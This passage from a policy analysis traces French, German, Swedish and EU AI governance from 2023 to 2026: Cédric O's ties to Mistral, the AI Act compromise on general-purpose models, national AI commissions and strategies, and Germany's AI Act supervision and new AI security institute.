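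Regulating only applications also posed a practical difficulty, because a hospital or a bank that builds a product on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. It would have had to answer for faults that only the developer could find and repair. Model cards would have helped somewhat, if they were accurate.

### Cédric O and Mistral

Cédric O left the government in May 2022. In June the HATVP, the French authority that polices conflicts of interest among public officials, allowed him to open a consulting firm, on conditions set out in its *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022). Until 20 May 2025 he could not lobby or work for the ministries for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs. He also could not lobby ministers who had served alongside him, or certain former advisers, for three years after they stopped working together.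 The authority suggested that he consult it before taking any client or stake in the digital sector. Its conditions concerned French ministries and officials, and it did not mention the EU institutions.

Through his firm, O became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024. He also sat on the expert committee advising the French government on AI. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, argued with him online in November 2023. Tegmark thought former officeholders should stay out of political activity on the subject they had handled in office.

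The dispute reached the French Senate on 20 December 2023 (Sénat, 2023). Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O of influencing France's position in order to weaken the Act, and said he had not declared Mistral to the HATVP. Barrot replied that checking for conflicts of interest was the HATVP's job, and that the government had listened to everyone and followed only the public interest. He did not say whether O had spoken to the ministry about the Act.

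Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported that the HATVP had confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on O. In February 2026 the HATVP's president, Jean Maïa, appeared before a parliamentary committee, where the deputy Philippe Latombe asked about a case that was plainly O's, without naming him. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Maïa answered that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its own conditions and that a new inspection plan was meant to help, but he did not say that O had broken those conditions.

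O gave his fullest reply under oath to a committee of inquiry on 13 May 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). He said his positions had not changed at all since he was a minister. He considered the original Act balanced and supported strict duties for risky uses, including AI for children, the field of his new company. He would also have accepted strict duties for companies with very many users. A threshold based on the computation used in training made no sense to him, because the same powerful model might be used to study clouds for the weather service or to recommend cat videos. He thought the compliance work was manageable for Mistral, which had raised a lot of money, but not for small start-ups.

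O signed the 2020 position paper favouring self-regulation while he was a minister, which supports his claim of consistency. But the HATVP's conditions limited whom he could lobby, whatever he believed, and someone who sincerely holds a view can still make a lot of money from it.

### The compromise

Negotiators met again on 27 November 2023 but made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The Commission had already circulated a compromise that dropped the term "foundation model" and required developers of particularly powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring. Just before the final talks in December, Table.Media reported that France still firmly opposed tough rules, while other countries, including its two partners, were more flexible.

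That month the negotiators reached a deal that kept two tiers. All developers of general-purpose models must document them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the kind of threshold that Aleph Alpha and Mistral had opposed. O told the inquiry that developers above the threshold must ask for authorisation, but the Act requires them only to notify the Commission.

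France did not give in at once. Almost two weeks after the deal, Barrot still spoke in his Senate answer of continuing discussions to protect Europe's capacity to innovate. France and Germany both accepted the text in February 2024. They had lost on the main point, but the compromise was probably tolerable because the Act lets developers use codes of practice to show compliance, it exempts many openly published models from part of the paperwork, and few models anywhere had reached the threshold. The lack of time probably also mattered, since Parliament faced elections in June and new negotiators would have taken over if the Act had failed.

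Mistral's partnership with Microsoft and its retreat from open source soon weakened the argument that had been made for the company. In early 2024 a deputy asked Marina Ferrari, the new secretary of state for digital affairs, about both moves, according to Assemblée nationale records. Barrot had told the Senate only weeks before the partnership that France did not want Europeans to be "vassals" of the United States.

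The Netherlands and the Nordic EU members did not join the November paper. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch state secretary for digitalisation, presented a government vision on generative AI in January 2024, after the December deal on the AI Act but before its final adoption. By then the Dutch were moving away from their wait-and-see policy of 2019.

### Bletchley and Seoul

France, Germany and the Netherlands signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI safety summit on 1 November 2023. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, intentionally or not. The EU also signed, but Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Norway did not sign individually. Economy minister Bruno Le Maire and Barrot represented France, according to the Assemblée nationale. In May 2024 France and Germany joined the Seoul Declaration, and the Netherlands joined the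 ministers' statement that accompanied it.

The November paper is difficult to reconcile with the Bletchley Declaration, issued less than three weeks earlier. France and Germany had agreed at Bletchley that a model's capabilities could be dangerous, but in the paper they placed the danger in applications. A government could hold both views if it thought voluntary commitments were enough for the models, and the three governments did refer to the G7's voluntary principles. But they did not mention catastrophic harm, and the only safety measures they wanted from developers were transparency and protection against abuse.

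Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, told Le Monde (2023) before the summit that he saw no contradiction between the British initiative and the Act, but that social networks had already shown the weakness of voluntary commitments. He also suspected large companies of talking about distant existential risks to draw attention away from immediate problems. That may have been true of some companies, but Mistral argued that nothing in the behaviour of these models justified new rules.

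### The French and Swedish commissions

France and Sweden both asked experts to rethink their strategies after ChatGPT. Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion chaired the French AI Commission, on which O sat. According to the Assemblée nationale, the government had asked the commission to adapt the strategy Villani first drew up to generative AI, rising energy use and an unprecedented inflow of capital. The commission presented 25 recommendations in March 2024. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, highlights three of the commission's aims, which were to make France a major centre for computing power, ease access to data and establish global governance of AI.

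Morin-Desailly had also objected to O's seat on the grounds that he and others on the committee blamed the CNIL, the data protection authority, for holding back innovation. His presence was a problem for the committee whether or not he persuaded anyone. The committee recommended easier access to data and more computing power, which benefit any developer of large models, and readers could not check whether it would have done so without him.

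Sweden's government appointed its AI Commission on 7 December 2023 under Carl-Henric Svanberg, a former head of Ericsson who sat on the board of the truck maker Volvo. *The AI Commission's Roadmap for Sweden* (2024) lists ten other members, among them professors, an information security specialist and several managers. The commission also chose seven "high-level experts", who signed the report too. Four were executive directors or board chairmen, including Börje Ekholm of Ericsson, and the others had held senior public posts. Jon Simonsson, who had led the government's earlier committee on technology policy, was one of the officials assisting them.

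The commission met 28 times and held more than 200 meetings with outside groups. Its deadline was 1 July 2025, but it delivered the report in November 2024 because it thought the decisions were urgent. Its main evidence of urgency was the Global AI Index, in which Sweden had fallen from 17th to 25th place in a year and ranked 57th for government strategy. The commission used AI to translate most of the report's nearly 70,000 words into English, which took a few days.

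The 75 proposals included free public access to advanced AI tools and a task force under the prime minister's office. Computer Weekly's *Swedish commission delivers roadmap to drive artificial intelligence reforms* put the extra spending at 1.5 billion euros over five years.

The Swedes discussed safety more openly than the first strategies had. They acknowledged the fear that AI might develop a will of its own and threaten human existence, and they listed existential risk among the security issues that a healthy AI sector must address. Their general answer was that the future is "in our own hands" and that passivity is the riskiest choice. This is a fair reply to fatalism, but it gives a government no guidance on handling a model that its developers cannot control. More practically, they proposed funding for research on AI and security, which the trade association TechSverige welcomed in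 *AI Commission raises the bar for government*.

The commission was less satisfied with the EU, calling it "problematic" that companies had delayed or cancelled the launch of AI services in Europe because of EU rules on AI and data. TechSverige noted that Ekholm had already concluded that AI development would have to take place outside the EU. His company therefore had a direct interest in the subject, although many Swedish firms without a seat on the commission also complained about delayed services.

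Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, received the report and said it would be "extremely interesting to read these proposals", according to the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *AI Commission has presented proposals to the Government*. TechSverige wanted the government to adopt the roadmap as its strategy and start immediately. Slottner promised prompt action during 2025, but the government's new AI strategy did not appear until 2026.

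## Who leads now and what they want, 2025 to 2026

Germany created a digital ministry in May 2025, and Sweden adopted a new strategy in February 2026. Ministers in France and Germany now often talked about "sovereignty", by which they mostly meant depending less on foreign AI. Germany also set up an institute to study the dangers of advanced models, a subject its 2018 strategy had left out.

### France

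In February 2025, Paris hosted the next international AI summit after Seoul. Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the French AI Commission, prepared it as President Macron's special envoy. That year France also created INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, and began the third phase of its AI strategy.

The government was less careful about who coordinated the strategy. Guillaume Avrin became national coordinator in January 2023 and left in mid-2025. The post then stood empty for about eight months, until March 2026, which suggests that the government thought it could manage without a coordinator. The national audit court found that about a third of Villani's 2018 recommendations were still largely unimplemented. The vacancy explains little of this, because the recommendations were already seven years old when Avrin left.

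Clara Chappaz was France's minister for AI and digital affairs before Anne Le Hénanff, who still held the post in November 2026. Chappaz joined Macron's staff in September 2026 as adviser on digital affairs, AI and France's attractiveness to investors, according to FW.MEDIA's *L'ELYSEE, VIGINUM, SANOFI, SPORE.BIO, CAILABS* (2026). A few days earlier, the government had appointed Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum as its ambassador for digital affairs and AI. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, proposed him, according to Satellifacts' *Adrien Abecassis : ambassadeur pour le numérique et l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

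Other ministers made the big announcements of 16 June 2026. Sébastien Lecornu, the prime minister, released another 655 million euros for developing AI. The announcements followed President Trump's decision to restrict Anthropic's latest models to Americans. Public Sénat's *IA : La France a-t-elle les moyens de rattraper son retard ?* (2026) describes that decision as an electric shock for Europe, and for France in particular.

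On the same day David Amiel, the minister for public action and public accounts, presented a plan for AI in the administration. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* that, to protect sensitive data, the state forbade officials to use tools such as ChatGPT and gave them a French model instead. Several tools became available to all state employees that day.

Le Hénanff defended a French "third way" in AI before the Senate's economic affairs committee on 4 November. Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi : quels sont les impacts de l'IA ?* (2026) reports that she wanted it to be sustainable, inclusive and sovereign, and not to depend on Chinese or American models. She also wanted the state to favour European suppliers and to use its own purchases to support French digital companies. Senators asked her about the environmental footprint of data centres, the gap between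 regions and the threat of cyberattacks.

Barrot had also warned against dependence on the United States as digital minister in 2023, but the government then hoped to help French developers mainly by sparing them regulation. Trump's decision has made the danger of dependence much easier to believe. Public purchasing is probably a better tool than lighter regulation because it gives companies revenue without weakening safety rules, though officials may have to work with weaker models. A French model is also not safer just because it is French, so the third way still needs answers to the questions INESIA was set up to study.

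### Germany's two ministries

Karsten Wildberger, a Christian Democrat, runs Germany's new Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation. In his May 2026 speech *zur Zwischenbilanz des neuen Bundesministeriums für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung nach einem Jahr*, he recalled that it started with seven people and an empty office. A year later it had 550 staff from six ministries. Dorothee Bär heads the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space, which is responsible for AI research. The opposition Greens examined her first year in office in a parliamentary question. The question and the federal government's reply were published as *Bilanz des ersten Regierungsjahres der Bundesministerin für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt* (2026).

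Germany's current AI plan is part of the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, the government's programme for research and new technologies. Bär's ministry published a summary of the AI roadmap, BMFTR (2026), in May 2026. The full roadmap, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), sets 25 milestones under four goals: economic value, capacity, innovation and health care. The government wants AI to account for 10 percent of Germany's economic output by 2030.

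The roadmap is much clearer than the 2018 strategy about who does what, because it lists partners for each milestone. These are some of the more ambitious ones:

| Milestone | Year | Federal ministries and agencies listed |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a powerful foundation model in Germany | 2027 | Research, economy |
| At least three European "frontier AI labs" | 2028 | SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation |
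| An EU "AI gigafactory", a very large computing centre, running in Germany | 2028 | Research, digital |
| AI in the core processes of more than half of small and medium-sized manufacturers | 2029 | Labour, economy, research |
| 4,000 AI start-ups, four times as many as in 2025 | 2030 | Economy, research, digital, environment |
| Data-centre capacity at least doubled, AI computing at least quadrupled | 2030 | Digital, research, economy |
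| A leading AI model, system or tool developed in Germany, or in Europe with German participation | 2030 | Research, SPRIND |

The research ministry appears on 15 of the 25 milestones and the digital ministry on eight. The health ministry has all eight health milestones, including one for more than 70 percent of health and care providers to use AI for documentation by 2028. Wildberger speaks for the government on AI more than anyone else, but Bär's ministry has more of the work. Wildberger's share is mainly data centres, the use of AI in public administration, and regulation.

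Some of the targets look optimistic. Few German companies used AI in 2020, and the roadmap's target is for more than half of smaller manufacturers to use it in their core processes by 2029. All federal measures depend on available money, according to a footnote.

A few months earlier, the Greens had asked what share of the Hightech Agenda's funds would go to AI in science. The research ministry's reply, Bundesregierung (2025), refers them to introductory remarks that contain no figure. The ministry also had no data on how many AI experts trained in Germany had moved abroad.

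The government gave more specific answers about professors. From 2020 to 2024 it filled 20 Humboldt professorships in AI, which bring leading researchers from abroad to Germany permanently. These count toward the 100 new AI professorships promised in 2018, though the reply does not give a total. Three graduate schools for AI had supported 420 master's and doctoral students.

In his September 2026 speech *zum Haushaltsgesetz 2027*, Wildberger told the Bundestag that Germany had almost 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, including 500 megawatts for AI. The roadmap's target therefore means at least 2 gigawatts for AI by 2030, and he said Germany was on course. The draft budget gave his ministry about 1.44 billion euros, plus 3.75 billion from a special fund. About 2.6 billion would go to broadband and 1 billion to digital administration. He pointed to current and planned investment for the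 data centres, and the roadmap names business as the main partner.

In April 2026 he had told an industry audience that AI had "absolute priority" in the government. According to the speech published by the Bundesregierung (2026), his ministry was already using AI agents to help process permits for complex infrastructure projects and wanted to extend them to many other kinds of permit.

Members of the Bundestag complained in a published question that Germany's voice in European digital policy was weaker than it needed to be, because responsibilities were unclear, ministries had not agreed on positions and resources were too scarce. The new ministry was supposed to solve these problems. It has brought many officials together, but the roadmap still divides responsibility for AI among at least eight ministries.

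### How Germany supervises the AI Act

Wildberger explained his view of the AI Act on 20 March 2026, in a Bundestag speech on implementing it. He began with the example of a young Munich founder whose AI made production up to 20 percent more efficient. He said her first customer was in the United States because the legal framework there was faster and the product easier to deploy. He argued that if Europe regulated away every risk in advance, others would set the standards and Europeans would have no chance to include their values.

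The story is not strong evidence against the Act, because Wildberger did not say which rule had hindered the founder, and software that improves a production process would often not count as high-risk. Nor did he oppose the Act as such. He told the members that safety was "our moat" rather than "a brake". He called well-made EU rules a potential advantage for Europe as a place to do business, and thought that trustworthiness would help companies compete in health care, administration and industry.

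The bill he presented named the German authorities that would enforce the Act. He rejected a new "AI super-authority", partly to save money and partly because he thought further centralisation might be unconstitutional. He also promised to add no German requirements to the European ones. The Bundestag passed the law in June, and it took effect on 29 July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force.

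The main competent authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates networks such as telecommunications. According to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the work is divided as follows:

- The agency supervises AI in sensitive areas such as the management of workers, critical infrastructure and education. In its own areas it also checks for prohibited practices and enforces the transparency duties.
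- Existing authorities keep the sectors they know. BaFin, the financial supervisor, deals with finance, and the media authorities of the federal states deal with media.
- A coordination centre at the agency helps the other authorities with difficult decisions.
- Citizens can send complaints to the agency, which passes them on where necessary.
- Small companies can test systems in a "regulatory sandbox", where they develop an AI system under controlled conditions with advice from the regulator.

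Industry was fairly pleased with the law. *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), a statement from the digital industry association Bitkom, called it good news for companies that develop or use AI, because they would know who was responsible for what. The internet industry association eco (2026) also welcomed the agency's central role but objected that the coordination centre could not give instructions to the other authorities. This is a serious weakness if two authorities interpret the same duty differently, because a company would then depend on their willingness to agree.

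### A German institute for AI safety

In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to create an AI security institute. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) says the issue gained wider attention during a public debate over whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, against the German financial system. DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reports that Wildberger announced an institute modelled on the British one. Bitkom (2026) said Germany was catching up with Britain, the United States and France, which already had institutes.

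Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) dates the start of the institute's work in Berlin to 31 August. The institute is "virtual" for now, meaning it relies on staff from the Federal Office for Information Security, which handles cybersecurity, and the Bundesnetzagentur, which covers safety more broadly. According to Invest in Berlin, they examine what leading models can do in cyberattacks and, increasingly, the risk that people lose control of powerful systems. Alexander Dobrindt, the interior minister, shares responsibility with Wildberger and stresses that AI must stay controllable.

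This is a change from the first German strategy, and it came from outside the normal strategy process. The roadmap appeared a month before the Security Council's decision, and none of its 25 milestones concerns dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

The institute cannot order a developer to do anything. LawAI describes its mandate as purely non-regulatory and separate from the EU's AI Office and the national authorities that enforce the Act. In practice they are less separate, because the Bundesnetzagentur is part of the institute and also enforces the Act. A developer might hesitate to show an unreleased model to an agency that could later investigate one of its products. But the agency will understand those products better if its staff have tested the models inside them. The government had not settled the institute's permanent legal form when work began, and Wählisch thought that many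 of the open questions would determine what the institute could achieve.

### Sweden and Norway

Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson and Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, signed Sweden's strategy of February 2026. The strategy aims to put Sweden among the world's top ten AI countries. This goal is more modest than the one set in 2018, but still far above the ranking that had alarmed the Swedish AI Commission.

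The strategy also provides for a national AI coordinator. France's experience suggests that the coordinator needs a budget, or at least the prime minister's interest. On 12 June the government named the authorities that would supervise the AI Act, and in July it issued an order on cybersecurity and new AI models. All of these decisions came before the parliamentary election of September 2026.

Norway, as a country outside the EU, has been working on an AI bill of its own.

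### The Digital Omnibus and the German critics

In November 2025, while countries were still choosing their supervisors, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to amend and delay parts of the AI Act. Wildberger told the Bundestag in March 2026 that the German government was pressing for improvements and taking an active part in the negotiations. In September he reported that Germany had "successfully" argued in Brussels for rules that allow innovation and limit concrete risks, but he did not say which changes he meant.

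Menhard (2026), in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, reports that he was still calling for more at the government's digital summit in Berlin that autumn, including large-scale deregulation and a clear strategy for computing power. In his keynote he divided people into "Team No", which raises concerns about AI, and his own "Team Yes", which he invited everyone to join.

Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, wanted the summit to discuss whether people could reach a public office online, find reliable information and keep their privacy. Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, a trade association, thought it right for politicians to take the lead on AI but found the discussion largely empty. She wanted a debate on what Germany should and should not use AI for, and on how to protect democracy, security and data. According to Menhard,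 the organisers had either not invited civil society groups or moved them to side events. The German ministries had treated such groups similarly when they wrote the first strategy in 2018.

Wildberger replied that AI could become the main driver of the economy, and that Germany would fall behind if it hesitated. This is a reason to invest in AI, but it does not answer Dittmann or Horstmann, who were not asking Germany to stop. It also fits badly with his statement in March that safety was Germany's moat, because someone has to look for a system's faults before others can trust it.

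Wildberger told the Bundestag that the gains from AI had to reach people, because machines do not buy food or go on holiday. On 1 December Rhein-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* (2026) reported that he expected a strong boost to growth, but also that AI might make it harder for young people to start their careers.

Menhard also mentions research by the campaign group LobbyControl on personal connections between Wildberger and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and suggests these connections explain the summit's agenda. That is speculation, since a minister with Wildberger's views could easily have planned the same summit without knowing Altman.

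Horstmann's criticism of "sovereign" AI is harder to dismiss. The word was in the summit's motto, but Menhard found that no one in the government explained whether it meant models developed in Europe or open-source models from anywhere. Horstmann pointed out that the most capable models used in Germany came from the United States and were deeply integrated into common software, and argued that only open-source AI would give users full control.

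Germany has formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Canada. According to Menhard, its main result so far is that the Canadian company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, the developer the German government had enthusiastically supported in 2023.
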